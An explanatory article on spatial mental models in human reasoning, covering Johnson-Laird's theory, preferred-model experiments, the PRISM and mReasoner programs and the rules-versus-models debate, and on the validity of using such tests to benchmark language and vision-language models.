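# Spatial mental models in human cognition and their use as a benchmark for machine spatial reasoning

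## Mental models, cognitive maps and tests of spatial reasoning

A spatial mental model is a person's mental representation of where things are, from which the person can read off relations that nobody stated. Suppose that on a table, a fork is to the left of the scissors and a spoon is to the right of the scissors. The fork is then to the left of the spoon, although neither statement mentions the two together. Someone who has drawn or imagined the three objects in a row needs little further reasoning to see this, because placing the fork and the spoon on either side of the scissors also fixes their positions relative to each other.

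Psychologists have studied inferences of this sort for decades, along with related skills such as imagining an object turned around or a room seen from another chair. Researchers in artificial intelligence now give similar problems to neural networks and have adopted much of the psychologists' vocabulary along with their tests. For instance, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Multi-View Geometry for Spatial Intelligence*, want a network to combine two snapshots of a room into one model and rotate that model to a new viewpoint. For the rotation, they cite Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler's 1971 work on mental rotation in people. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about whether the psychological terms fit the machines.

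### Models, images, propositions and maps

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, whose theory made the term "mental model" standard in the study of reasoning, holds that people build such a model when they perceive a scene and can build one when they understand a description. In *Mental models and human reasoning*, Johnson-Laird (2010) describes these models as iconic as far as possible, meaning that their structure corresponds to the structure of what they represent. He takes the term "iconic" from the nineteenth-century logician Charles Sanders Peirce. A seating plan is iconic, unlike an alphabetical guest list, because names that are side by side on the plan belong to people who will sit side by side.

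A visual image is more specific than a mental model. *Differences between Spatial and Visual Mental Representations* (Sima, Schultheis and Barkowsky, 2013) explains this with a three-object problem. An image has to fix the distances between the objects, whereas a model can represent only their order. An image also shows things from one fixed perspective, according to the theory's website, *What are mental models?* People who have been blind from birth form three-dimensional spatial representations, which Johnson-Laird gives as an example of iconic representations that nobody could visualise.

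In this literature, a proposition is a sentence-like string of symbols, such as leftOf(fork, scissors), that is not laid out like the objects it describes. A reasoner needs rules to get from the two stated propositions to the answer. One rule turns rightOf(spoon, scissors) into leftOf(scissors, spoon). Another lets the reasoner infer "x is left of z" from "x is left of y" and "y is left of z". Together, these rules yield leftOf(fork, spoon).

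*The Predictive Power of Spatial Relational Reasoning Models* describes a Lisp program that implements Johnson-Laird's theory and also reaches its answer by building a layout. For a problem of the same form, the program puts the first object at (0, 0, 0), the second at (1, 0, 0) and the third in the first free place to the right, (2, 0, 0). It then inspects the layout and finds that the first object is left of the third. The answer alone does not show whether it came from rules or a layout.

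People seem to use both. Johnson-Laird (1981), in *The Form and Function of Mental Models*, illustrates the contrast with the maze at Hampton Court Palace. A lost visitor comes to a familiar turning, imagines going right and reaching a dead end, and so goes left. That visitor is using a model of the maze. Another visitor also goes left, but does so because they remember being told to keep turning left.

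Johnson-Laird and Kannan Mani looked for the difference in what people remember. Twenty participants heard descriptions of five objects, for example a spoon to the left of a knife, a plate to the right of the knife, a fork in front of the spoon and a cup in front of the knife. Half of the descriptions were determinate, meaning that each fitted exactly one layout. The other half differed by a single word and each fitted two layouts. After comparing eight descriptions with diagrams, the participants took an unexpected memory test. They ranked four descriptions by how closely they resembled the one they had heard: the original, a reworded version that followed from the same layout, and two foils with a different meaning.

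For determinate descriptions, participants ranked the original and the reworded version above both foils on 88% of trials, against 58% for indeterminate ones (chance was about 17%). Memory for the wording showed the opposite pattern. Participants ranked the original above the reworded version on 68% of trials for determinate descriptions and 88% for indeterminate ones (chance was 50%). So people who could settle on one layout tended to remember it and forget the sentences, while people who could not tended to remember the sentences. Johnson-Laird concluded that no single kind of representation could explain this crossover. The sample was small, but every participant followed the main trend in memory for the layouts.

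A cognitive map is a representation of places or items and the relations among them. The classic example is the map formed by an animal that has explored a maze and can then plan a route it has never taken. Such a map represents a lasting environment and grows with experience, while a mental model of how some cutlery is arranged need only last until a question about it is answered. The distinction is not sharp, however, since Johnson-Laird describes a visitor at Hampton Court as having a mental model of a maze and compares the visitor with a laboratory rat.

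Writers on AI use the term even more broadly. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, treat "schemata", "mental models" and "cognitive maps" as different names for representations that capture underlying structure and support behaviour beyond direct experience. They look for such maps in networks that answer questions about family trees and people's ages, which involve no physical space. *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses "cognitive map" for a written top-down plan of where objects are, which a network either receives as input or writes out before it answers. Researchers can check this text against the true layout, but a correct plan does not by itself show what the network represents internally.

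### From Craik and Tolman to Johnson-Laird

Peirce had an early form of the idea behind the theory of mental models. In an 1896 passage quoted on the theory's website, he described reasoning as forming a diagram of the stated facts and perceiving in it "relations not explicitly mentioned in the premisses".

The phrase "small-scale model" comes from *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) by the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. He wrote that an organism carrying such a model of the outside world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives before choosing one. Someone designing a bridge, for example, translates the situation into symbols, works on the symbols, and translates the result back into a prediction about the bridge, which is much cheaper than building it and sending a train across. By a model Craik meant any physical or chemical system with a similar "relation-structure"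 to the process it imitates, and he stressed that the two need not look alike. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that combines oscillations to reproduce the rise and fall of the tide at a given place.

Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024), in *Reasoning about possibilities*, point out how far Craik's view is from the later theory. Kelvin's tide predictor has the right inputs and outputs, but it is not iconic because its structure does not resemble the earth, the moon and the tides. Craik also thought that reasoning depends on verbal rules, not models. A neural network that gives correct answers about layouts might be a model in the same sense as the tide predictor, without containing anything arranged like the layout.

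The American psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the term "cognitive map" in his 1948 article "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men". According to Delmore, in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, philosophers and psychologists acclaim the article as an early explanation of behaviour by inner representations, and as Tolman's break with behaviourism, the school that tried to do without them. Delmore thinks this reading badly distorts the text by projecting later psychology onto it. If so, much of the term's current meaning comes from Tolman's successors.

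Johnson-Laird's theory began independently of Craik's, more than 25 years later, as an account of how people understand discourse. He set it out in a 1980 article, "Mental Models in Cognitive Science", and then in the 1983 book *Mental Models*, which grew out of seven talks at Stanford University (*A Model Science*, London Review of Books). The article's abstract, reproduced in Rapaport's *Philip N. Johnson-Laird's Theory of Mental Models* (2011), argues that mental models differ from visual images and from propositions, and that people construct a model from propositional representations of a spatial description. Barbara Tversky's 1991 chapter "Spatial mental models" is a landmark for the compound term. *SpatialText* (2026), a benchmark of spatial understanding for language models, still cites her chapter and Johnson-Laird's book.

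### Egocentric and allocentric coding

An egocentric spatial code gives positions relative to the observer's position and heading, as in "the fork is on my left" or "the door is behind me." An allocentric code gives positions relative to the surroundings, as in "the fork is nearer the window than the spoon is." When the observer walks around the table, the egocentric relations change but the allocentric ones do not.

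Left and right swap for diners who sit opposite each other, which amounts to changing the sign of each object's position. Suppose the fork, the scissors and the spoon lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line running from one diner's left to right. For the diner opposite, they lie at 0, −1 and −2. The fork now has the highest number, so it is to the right of the spoon. The scissors are between the other two for both diners.

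The linguist Stephen Levinson instead distinguishes three frames of reference: relative (the viewer's left and right), intrinsic (an object's own sides, as in "in front of the car") and absolute (fixed bearings such as north). MentalMap, the text-only benchmark in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), covers all three in eight languages. In tests with photographs, the picture shows the scene from the camera's viewpoint, but a question about what lies to the left of someone on the sofa requires that person's viewpoint.

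### How networks take in words and pictures

A language model is a neural network that continues text. As Qin and colleagues describe, the model divides the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token an initial vector, a long list of numbers. A sequence of layers then updates these vectors. Within each layer, a mechanism called self-attention retrieves information from earlier positions, so the vector for "spoon" can include information about the scissors. The model then outputs a probability for each possible next token. Given the two sentences about the table and the words "The fork is to the", a model that can solve the problem will give "left" a higher probability than "right".

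The network acquires this ability in training, much of which consists of predicting the next token in very large bodies of text. No programmer puts in a row of objects or a set of coordinates. If something like a layout forms inside the network, it forms because it helped with prediction, and researchers have to look for it. *What are mental models?* rules out this possibility in advance, on the grounds that networks, "deep or shallow", cannot represent negation and that nobody can scan them to yield inferences. This claim concerns networks as a format for representations and does not settle what a trained network may have learned to compute.

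A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Typically, a neural network called a vision encoder divides each image into patches and converts them into vectors, or visual tokens, which enter the language model's sequence alongside the words. Each visual token comes with a position in the flat image but no distance from the camera, so the model has to estimate depth from cues such as apparent size, overlap and height in the frame. When it is given several photographs of one room, it must also infer the camera positions.

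### Benchmarks, chance levels and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers can use to score many models in the same way. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) likens benchmarks to psychological tests. Testers cannot measure intelligence or working memory directly, as they can height, so they infer these abilities from people's answers. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is meant to measure.

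The chance level is the accuracy expected from guessing. It is 50% for questions with two options, 25% for questions with four, and a weighted average for a test that mixes them. The spatial reasoning part of *SAVU-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark that combines sound and vision, has 66 questions with two options and 15 with four, so its chance level is (66 × 0.50 + 15 × 0.25) / 81, or about 45%. A score of 45% on this part is no evidence of spatial reasoning, though it would be well above chance if every question had four options.

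Some simple strategies beat blind guessing. If "left" is the right answer more often than the others, a model that always answers "left" will score above chance. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) compares models against such a constant-answer baseline. Its hosted models have raw scores from 41.3% to 68.9%, and four of them are within thirteen points of the baseline. Adjusting for the baseline changes the range to 4.8 to 50.7. The ranking stays the same, but the weakest models do little better than the constant answer. Another control is to remove the images. *KilometerVision* (2026), a benchmark about large-scale spaces, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with blank frames, and its score fell to chance, so that model, at least, could not work out the answers from the wording of the questions.

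A human baseline is the score that people get on a benchmark's questions, or more often on a sample of them. For *KilometerVision*, 18 crowd-workers with advanced English together gave ten answers to each of 337 questions, and 71.3% of their answers were correct. "Human level" on that benchmark is nearly 30 points short of a perfect score, and a different group of people might have scored differently.

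### From a score to a process

Much of the work that gives human spatial tests to machines relies, openly or not, on an inference of this form:

1. People pass test T by means of process P.
2. The machine passes (or fails) T.
3. So the machine has (or lacks) P.

T might be a set of questions like the one about the fork, and P the building of a mental model. The inference is not valid as it stands, because the way people answer the questions doesn't guarantee that a machine must build a mental model to pass, or that anything that builds one would pass. Without the first guarantee, a pass doesn't show that the machine has P, and without the second, a failure doesn't show that it lacks P.

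Correct answers alone don't show that people use mental models, because formal rules for "left of" yield the same answers. Rapaport's bibliography lists a series of exchanges in the 1990s between Johnson-Laird and critics such as Lance Rips over whether people reason with models or formal rules. To settle the dispute, psychologists had to look at which problems people find harder, how long they take and what mistakes they make.

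A model's score on a spatial reasoning test can depend on how the scene is presented. In *CueClash*, Dan (2026) showed three leading vision-language models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, a rendered scene and asked whether a pink cube would fit between a cylinder and a sphere. In the picture, the cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap is 60, because the cube is nearer the camera. On the ground, the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85, so the cube fits easily. All three models answered that it does not fit, but when shown a map of the same scene from above, all three answered that it does. Across the benchmark's five spatial relations, they were right 99 to 100% of the time when given ground coordinates and a definition of each relation. The picture scores alone could have led a tester to conclude, wrongly, that these models cannot compare a width with a gap.

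A model can also pass a spatial test through a shortcut, without the ability the test is meant to measure. In ordinary photographs the taller silhouette usually belongs to the taller object, so a model can often read the answer off the flat picture without recovering the layout. Dan balanced the statements so that this cue is right on exactly half of them, and a model that follows it alone scores 50%. Similarly, Fu and colleagues caution that higher accuracy after training does not by itself establish that a network has acquired a spatial capability, so they also try to decode the scene from its internal states.

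Psychologists call the general problem the gap between performance and competence, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) finds that researchers on language models often overlook it. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) also questions whether a human test measures the same trait when a language model takes it. In 2025, Wang and colleagues found that vision-language models did poorly on MindCube, their benchmark of rooms and objects seen from a few sides, and inferred that such models do not form internal spatial representations. They may have been right about the models they tested, but a model that had represented the layout could have scored just as badly if it misread the question or one of the photographs.

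## How people build a mental model of a described layout

Johnson-Laird's theory divides reasoning about a described layout into three stages. A person builds a model of the layout, reads a conclusion off it, and then looks for another model that fits the same description but makes the conclusion false. If they find none, they take the conclusion to be valid, meaning that it must be true whenever the description is. In *Mental Models in Spatial Reasoning*, Knauff, Rauh and colleagues (1998) call these stages construction, inspection and variation.

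The theory is meant to explain mistakes as well as correct answers. Models take up working memory, which holds a small amount of information while people use it. Descriptions that fit several layouts should therefore cause more errors than descriptions that fit only one.

### Construction, inspection and variation

Ruth Byrne and Johnson-Laird tested the theory with problems about five objects on a table. In one problem, the jug is to the right of the cup and the plate is to the left of the cup. The knife is in front of the plate, and the fork is in front of the jug. Participants had to say where the knife is in relation to the fork.

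During construction, a person adds each object as the description mentions it. The result looks like this from above, with the viewer at the bottom:

```
plate    cup    jug
knife           fork
```

The person inspects the layout and finds that the knife is to the left of the fork, which was not in any of the sentences. The person then tries to rearrange the objects without making any of the sentences false. No other order is possible here, so the conclusion is valid.

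Knauff and colleagues add that once people have built the model, they only need to keep the model in memory and can forget the sentences, as they tended to do in Mani and Johnson-Laird's memory experiment. Knauff's group also tested more directly whether people combine the sentences into one model. Participants read three statements that linked four items and fitted several layouts, then gave a possible relation for each of the three pairs that the statements had left open. Answers that are possible individually can still contradict each other. For example, if A is to the left of both B and C, and C is to the left of D, then B could be to the left of C, or D could be to the left of B, but not both. When all three of a participant's answers were possible individually, they nearly always fitted a single layout, although the experimenters had chosen problems in which this would seldom happen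 by chance.

In *An integrated cognitive model of visuospatial relation tracking*, Khemlani, Bio and Trafton (2026) set out the principles behind the three stages. Models are iconic, with one token for each object. Some information, such as negation, has no spatial counterpart, so people have to add it to the model as a symbolic tag. Models are also coherent, so a single model cannot place the cup both to the left of the plate and not to the left of it. A person who wants to consider both possibilities has to build two models.

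The remaining principle is that relations emerge from a model's structure. Johnson-Laird (1988), in *Reasoning by rule or model?*, applies it to the inference from "A is left of B" and "B is left of C" to "A is left of C". He holds that people draw this conclusion from their knowledge of what "left of" means, without a stored rule for the inference. On his account, that knowledge lets them put tokens in the right places and check whether the relation holds between any two of them. Once they have placed A, B and C in a row, they will find that A is also left of C.

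### Descriptions that fit two layouts

Byrne and Johnson-Laird made the first problem ambiguous by changing one sentence. The plate is now to the left of the jug, and nothing fixes its position relative to the cup:

```
plate    cup    jug           cup    plate    jug
knife           fork                 knife    fork
```

The knife is to the left of the fork in both layouts, so the answer is the same as before. To be sure of it, however, a person has to consider both. In another version the fork is in front of the cup, and the two layouts disagree:

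```
plate    cup    jug           cup    plate    jug
knife    fork                 fork   knife
```

The correct response is then that nothing follows about the knife and the fork.

In a study published in 1989 as "Spatial reasoning", Byrne and Johnson-Laird gave 18 adults four problems of each type. The adults were correct on 70% of the problems with one possible layout, 46% of those with two layouts that gave the same answer, and 8% of those with two layouts that gave different answers. A rival theory based on formal rules predicted that problems with two layouts and one answer would be easier than problems with one layout, so the fall from 70% to 46% counts against it.

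The 8% suggests that people rarely compared both layouts. Someone who builds only the layout on the left will wrongly answer that the knife is to the left of the fork. But that person would get the other ambiguous problem right, because either layout gives the correct answer. Overlooking a layout therefore can't explain the fall from 70% to 46%. Johnson-Laird's explanation is that dealing with two models strains working memory. If so, many participants must have noticed the ambiguity but couldn't work out what followed from it.

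Schaeken, Breugelmans and Janssens (2014), in *Spatial Reasoning*, gave the same types of problem to 48 psychology students in Leuven. Those without training were right on 90% of the problems with one layout, 58% of those with two layouts that agreed and 54% of those with two that disagreed. Ambiguity reduced accuracy by about as much as before, but these students were much better at recognising when there was no definite answer. The instructions had told them to write this down if they thought it was the case.

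Another group first watched an instructor solve two problems on a blackboard. In the second problem, a kiwi and an orange were both to the right of a cherry. The instructor drew the orange to the right of the kiwi, wondered aloud whether that was the only place for it, and then drew it between the cherry and the kiwi. After this short lesson, the students were right on 83% of the ambiguous problems that had an answer and 77% of those that didn't. Many people can evidently find the second layout once they know to look for it.

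Children's results look more like those of people who build one layout and stop. Schaeken and colleagues found that untrained nine-year-olds answered 60% of problems correctly when the description fit one layout, 62% when it fit two layouts that gave the same answer, and 12% when it fit two that gave different answers. The eleven-year-olds scored 85%, 82% and 56%. Neither age group showed the added difficulty that adults had when two layouts gave the same answer. The comparison with adults is loose because the children chose among four answers and had an easier question, about which object was furthest to one side.

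Limited memory is probably not the only reason people consider a single arrangement. In *Schoolchildren's Spatial Reasoning*, Demiddele, Schaeken and Heyman tested 348 children aged eight to twelve on problems about pieces of clothing, and let some of them take notes. The children who could take notes spontaneously drew the items in their spatial order, but usually considered only one arrangement even when others mattered. They could have drawn a second arrangement without having to keep the first in memory.

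### The layout people build first

When a description fits several layouts, most people build the same one first, which psychologists call the preferred mental model. *Spatial reasoning*, on the theory's website, describes it as the layout with "the best chance of being mentally constructed".

Some of the evidence comes from problems about intervals, or stretches of a line. Phrases such as "to the right of" are vague when objects lie diagonally from each other, so Knauff and colleagues used 13 exactly defined relations from AI research. In one problem, X touches Y from the left, and Y lies completely inside Z. If Y runs from 3 to 5 and Z from 2 to 6, X has to end at 3. It can begin before 2 and overlap the edge of Z, begin exactly at 2, or begin after 2 and lie inside Z. Excluding the trivial relation "equals", two relations can be combined in 144 ways, 72 of which allow more than one answer.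 Participants had to give one possible relation between X and Z. In all 72 cases, a significant majority gave the same answer, which in this example was the overlap.

When objects are in a row, the layout people prefer depends on what they do when the nearest suitable place is occupied. In the ambiguous table problem, the cup is already next to the jug when the plate has to go somewhere to the left of the jug. A person can put the plate at the free end of the row, which gives plate, cup, jug. Ragni, Knauff and Nebel (2005) call this "first free fit" in *A Computational Model for Spatial Reasoning with Mental Models*. The person can instead move the cup aside and put the plate directly next to the jug, which is called "first fit".

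Georg Jahn, Knauff and Johnson-Laird tested the two principles against each other. Twenty-four students in Tübingen read three statements that allowed four arrangements of four objects in a row. They said whether any layout made all the statements true, and then wrote one down using the objects' initials. Ragni and colleagues report that 65% of these layouts followed first free fit and only about 10% followed first fit. Random choice would have produced each arrangement 25% of the time. People seem to avoid moving an object once they have placed it, even if this puts the new object further from the one it was described with.

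The direction people read in also affects the layout they imagine. Jahn and his co-authors found in 2007 that people who read that a table is between a TV and a chair more often imagined the TV on the left. But their participants all read from left to right. Castelain and Van der Henst (2021), in *The Influence of Language on Spatial Reasoning*, describe a later comparison in which Spanish and Moroccan participants drew such scenes. In the Spanish group, 70.7% of the drawings placed the objects from left to right in the order the sentence named them, while 61.7% of those in the Moroccan group ran from right to left.

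Castelain and Van der Henst also tested whether reading habits affect how people inspect a model, using problems with only one possible layout. French students worded 61% of their correct conclusions with "left", as in "the lemons are to the left of the kiwis", which suggests that they had scanned the model from left to right. Students in Yemen, who read Arabic, used "left" in 47% of theirs. The Yemeni students had no clear preference for either direction, so reading habits can't be the only influence on how people scan a layout.

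### Why people miss the alternatives

In four experiments reported in *Preferred and Alternative Mental Models in Spatial Reasoning*, Rauh, Hagen and colleagues (2005) found that when a description fits several layouts, people build a single preferred model and find inferences that agree with it easier than those that hold only in an alternative. The results also supported the idea that people reach alternatives by making small local changes to the preferred model instead of starting again from the description. The more changes an alternative requires, the more likely people are to miss it.

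In *An ACT-R Approach to Reasoning about Spatial Relations*, Brüssow, Frorath and colleagues (2012) measured how fast errors grow with this distance. In their ambiguous problems, A was to the left of B and C, and C was to the left of D. First free fit gives the order ABCD. Swapping B and C gives ACBD, and then swapping B and D gives ACDB. Participants read the premises and then judged whether a further statement was true in at least one possible layout. The researchers analyzed data from 24 students, after excluding four others who did not score above chance.

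| Layout needed to accept the statement | Errors | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| The only layout (unambiguous description) | 6% | 4.4 s |
| Preferred layout, ABCD | 18% | 4.8 s |
| One swap away, ACBD | 41% | 5.7 s |
| Two swaps away, ACDB | 65% | 5.4 s |

With a layout two swaps away, people tended to reject statements that could well be true, so they made more errors than the 50% expected from guessing between yes and no. The response times fit the account less well. Correct answers should have taken longest when people needed two swaps, but they did not. Brüssow and colleagues suspect that some of the few correct answers in that condition were guesses, or came from people who had skipped a step.

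Averages also hide differences between people. *The Predictive Power of Spatial Relational Reasoning Models* includes an experiment in which 51 participants read descriptions such as this: the pear is to the left of the apricot, the fig and the kiwi are each to the left of the pear, and the cherry is to the left of the kiwi. They then saw an arrangement and judged whether it fitted. Three arrangements do:

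| Arrangement | How a person would build it | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| cherry, kiwi, fig, pear, apricot | first free fit throughout | 79% |
| cherry, fig, kiwi, pear, apricot | a mixture of both principles | 74% |
| fig, cherry, kiwi, pear, apricot | first fit throughout | 67% |

The acceptance rates are averages over four problems of this kind. They follow the expected order, but only 61% of participants individually showed that order, even counting ties as consistent with it. The effect is also smaller than in Jahn's experiment, perhaps because checking an arrangement on a screen is easier than thinking of one.

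### PRISM, a program that builds preferred models

Ragni and Knauff (2013), in *A Theory and a Computational Model of Spatial Reasoning with Preferred Mental Models*, turned this account into a computer program called PRISM. The program represents spatial working memory as a grid of cells. A control process directs a "focus", a pointer that moves from cell to cell. The focus inserts objects, inspects the grid for new relations and, if necessary, moves objects to produce another layout.

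Ragni, Knauff and Nebel had described the procedure step by step for an earlier version of the program in 2005. Applied to the ambiguous table problem, it works as follows:

1. The program reads that the jug is to the right of the cup. The focus puts the jug in cell 0, moves left and puts the cup in cell −1.
2. The program reads that the plate is to the left of the jug. The focus goes back to the jug and tries the next cell to the left, but the cup is there. It returns to the jug and attaches a note that the plate has to be somewhere to its left. Then it moves on to the first free cell, −2, and puts the plate there.
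3. The focus puts the knife in front of the plate and the fork in front of the jug.
4. To answer the question, the focus starts from the fork, where it made its last insertion, and scans the occupied cells until it finds the knife. The direction of this movement gives the answer: the knife is to the left of the fork.

If the task is only to produce a conclusion, the program can stop after this single layout, which is how it makes human-like errors. To look for an alternative, it uses the note at the jug, which records that the plate can go anywhere to the left of the jug. The program can therefore move the plate one place to the right, past the cup. Without such notes it could not determine which objects it may move, because it has already discarded the sentences.

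Ragni and Knauff's PRISM also predicts difficulty from the number of operations the focus performs, whereas Johnson-Laird's original prediction depends on the number of models. In the 2005 version, building "the screwdriver is left of the hammer, the hammer is left of the pliers" counts as one unit per object, or three in total. If the first sentence is changed to "the hammer is right of the screwdriver", the layout is the same but the total is five, because the focus has to turn round and go back past the hammer. Two descriptions of the same layout can therefore differ in difficulty, which the number of models alone cannot explain.

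The order of the sentences matters for a similar reason. If the first sentence is about C and D and the second about A and B, the program has to start a separate grid, then merge the two when a later sentence connects B with C, which takes extra units. People find this order harder too. In an experiment by Knauff and colleagues, errors rose from about 40% when each sentence shared an object with the one before to 50% when the first two sentences had no object in common.

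*The Predictive Power of Spatial Relational Reasoning Models* tests how well PRISM predicts each person's answers, which is harder than predicting the group's average. On problems with compass directions, PRISM matched 71.9% of the answers. Johnson-Laird's Lisp program matched 57.1%, apparently because it builds a different layout first. But a third program, which links objects in a verbal queue and has no grid, also matched 71.9%. On the fruit arrangements, PRISM's 79.1% was no better than the best variants of the Lisp program, and a purely logical baseline reached 73.4%. The programs had access to each participant's answers beforehand and could adjust to them, so even these scores are generous. The comparison supports the idea that people prefer certain layouts, but it does not show that they build them on a grid like PRISM's.

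### mReasoner: from sentences to pictures

PRISM handles only described layouts. mReasoner, a program by Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, also applies the theory of mental models to reasoning about quantities, causes and time. One of its two procedures builds a single model and draws a conclusion from it. The other searches for alternative models and counterexamples, and can overturn that conclusion.

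The example of the fork, the scissors and the spoon comes from the program mReasoner. It first turns each sentence into a short record of the object to be placed, the reference object, the dimension and the side. It then uses these records to build the row of fork, scissors and spoon. To check whether the fork is to the left of the spoon, it scans the row for the two tokens and compares their positions.

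Until recently the program could read only sentences. Khemlani, Bio and Trafton have added a part that builds the same kind of model from an image or a frame of video:

1. A neural network called YOLO detects the objects and gives each one a label and a bounding box, the rectangle that encloses it in the image.
2. The program lays a grid over the image and puts each label in the cell that contains most of the object's area. Several objects can share a cell.
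3. It removes empty rows and columns. If the fork, the scissors and the spoon were in columns 1, 3 and 5, they are now in columns 1, 2 and 3.
4. mReasoner scans the result in the same way as a model built from sentences. It can then report, for example, that the scissors are between the fork and the spoon, or that the fork is the leftmost object.

After the second step, the program no longer needs the image. Moving an object slightly within a cell doesn't change the model, but moving it into another cell can change its relations all at once. Khemlani and colleagues link this to sudden changes in how people interpret a scene when an object shifts slightly.

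Three parameters control the process. "Cellsize" sets the size of the grid cells, and larger cells are more likely to put two objects in the same place. "Compression" is the probability of skipping an empty cell, so at 0 the model keeps all empty space and at 1 it keeps none. "Distance" is how far apart two objects can be for the program to accept a relation between them. At 1, for instance, they must be adjacent.

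To compare the program with people, the researchers ran a simpler, larger version of a 1995 study by William Hayward and Michael Tarr. They recruited 102 people online and excluded two who failed attention checks. Each participant saw 24 images of two balls labelled with letters and answered questions such as "Is the H ball above the W ball?" The questions covered left, right, above and below, at three ranges of distance between 70 and 280 pixels. The answers agreed with formal definitions of the relations 94% of the time, with little difference between relations or distances.

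Khemlani and colleagues then ran 100 simulated participants at each of 150 combinations of settings and chose the combination that best matched the human answers. At those settings, the program's answers had a correlation of 0.94 with the human answers, and the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical gap between them, was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the four relations separately, the correlations were between 0.93 and 0.96 and the errors between 0.16 and 0.18. These errors cannot all come from the same calculation, because pooling four errors of at most 0.18 could not produce 0.25.

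The fit shows that mReasoner can give human-like answers, but it is weak evidence that people build such models when they look at a picture. A formula that compared the balls' coordinates would agree with 94% of the answers, and the best-fitting settings make mReasoner behave much like that formula. The cells are 70 pixels wide, the smallest size tested, and the distance limit is four cells, or 280 pixels, which covers every pair of balls in the experiment. Compression is 0, so the program keeps the empty space it was designed to remove.

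The task also lacked the ambiguity that makes described layouts difficult. A picture of two balls shows where both are, so a viewer doesn't have to choose which layout to build first or search for another. Psychologists inferred preferred mental models from the errors people make when a description fits more than one layout.

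## Whether people reason with models, rules or images

People find a described layout harder to reason about when the description fits two arrangements. Van der Henst (2002), in *Mental Model Theory versus the Inference Rule Approach in relational reasoning*, showed that a plausible set of formal rules predicts this difficulty, which many psychologists had for years taken as proof that people reason with mental models instead. Psychologists have therefore had to look for evidence beyond error rates, in memory, mental pictures and changes of viewpoint.

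### The case against formal rules

According to rule theories, people reason much as a logician writes a proof, by extracting the logical form of sentences and applying rules of inference to it, though they aren't aware of doing so. Suppose someone hears that the government subsidized the bank or the bank went broke, and then that the bank didn't go broke. They can use the rule "A or B; not B; therefore A" to conclude that the government subsidized the bank.

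*Against logical form* (Johnson-Laird, 2010) traces the idea to the psychologist Jean Piaget and lists Johnson-Laird's own 1975 proposal among the early versions. Lance Rips published a later version in 1994, and Martin Braine and David O'Brien another in 1998. In these theories, a problem is harder if its proof takes more steps or needs rules that are harder to apply.

The case against rule-based accounts rests on Byrne and Johnson-Laird's table problems. In both problems, the knife is in front of the plate and the fork is in front of the jug, so a person using rules needs to know how the plate and the jug are related. The person has to derive that relation in the determinate problem, but the ambiguous problem states it, so the person can skip that step and ignore the cup.

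Johnson-Laird argued in 1988 that rule theories must therefore predict better results on the ambiguous problem, but adults had done worse on it. Other researchers found the same pattern with relations in time and with abstract relations, and also took it as evidence against rule theories. Rips suggested that the irrelevant sentence about the cup made the ambiguous problem hard. But Schaeken, Girotto and Johnson-Laird found in 1998 that ambiguous problems were still harder when every sentence was relevant.

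### Seven steps for both problems

Van der Henst objects that this argument credits people who use rules with knowing in advance which sentences they will need. It does not credit people who build models with the same foresight. A more realistic rule user would work out the relation between every pair of objects, in case it turned out to be important. Van der Henst proposes six rules for doing this, partly simplified from a set that Byrne and Johnson-Laird had discussed:

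1. If y and z are both left of x, then y is left of z or z is left of y.
2. If y is left of z or z is left of y, and w is in front of z, then y is left of w or w is left of y.
3. If x is left of y, and z is in front of x, then z is left of y.
4. If x is left of y, and z is in front of y, then x is left of z.
5. If x is left of y, and y is left of z, then x is left of z.
6. x is left of y if and only if y is right of x.

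In both problems, the jug is to the right of the cup (sentence a), the knife is in front of the plate (c), and the fork is in front of the jug (d). The problems differ only in sentence b, where the plate is to the left of the cup in the determinate problem and to the left of the jug in the ambiguous one. The derivations follow, with the rule and its inputs in brackets.

| Step | Determinate problem | Ambiguous problem |
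|---|---|---|
| 1 | cup left of jug (rule 6: a) | cup left of jug (rule 6: a) |
| 2 | plate left of jug (rule 5: b, step 1) | cup left of plate, or plate left of cup (rule 1: step 1, b) |
| 3 | knife left of jug (rule 3: step 2, c) | cup left of knife, or knife left of cup (rule 2: step 2, c) |
| 4 | plate left of fork (rule 4: step 2, d) | cup left of fork (rule 4: step 1, d) |
| 5 | knife left of cup (rule 3: b, c) | knife left of jug (rule 3: b, c) |
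| 6 | cup left of fork (rule 4: step 1, d) | plate left of fork (rule 4: b, d) |
| 7 | knife left of fork (rule 4: step 3, d) | knife left of fork (rule 4: step 5, d) |

Both derivations take seven steps. Five objects form ten pairs, and the description covers four of them. Deriving each of the other six takes one step, and converting "right of" into "left of" takes one more.

However, the ambiguous problem leaves more to remember. Steps 2 to 7 of the determinate problem produce six simple statements. In the ambiguous problem, steps 2 and 3 each produce an "or" statement with two parts, which brings the total to eight if each part is counted separately. People also tend to find "or" statements harder, and rules 1 and 2 may be harder to apply than the others. So a rule theory can also predict that people will do worse on the ambiguous problem.

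Van der Henst's rules extend to the problems in which the two layouts give different answers, although he does not work through those problems. If the fork is in front of the cup, four of the six derived relations are "or" statements, including the one between the knife and the fork. That makes ten simple statements to remember. The rules therefore give the right order of difficulty for all three kinds of problem, but they don't explain why accuracy on this kind fell as low as 8%.

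The prediction doesn't depend on Rules 1 and 2, which might look as if they were invented to fit the results. Without them, a person would try one rule after another on the cup and the plate before realizing that their relation is unknown, and the failed attempts would add to the difficulty.

A reviewer of Van der Henst's article suggested a less demanding strategy, in which people combine only their latest conclusion with the next sentence. This strategy solves the determinate problem in four steps. In the ambiguous problem, the person knows after three steps only that the knife could be on either side of the cup. The next sentence is about the fork and the jug, which doesn't help. The person must either give up or start again from the plate and take two more steps.

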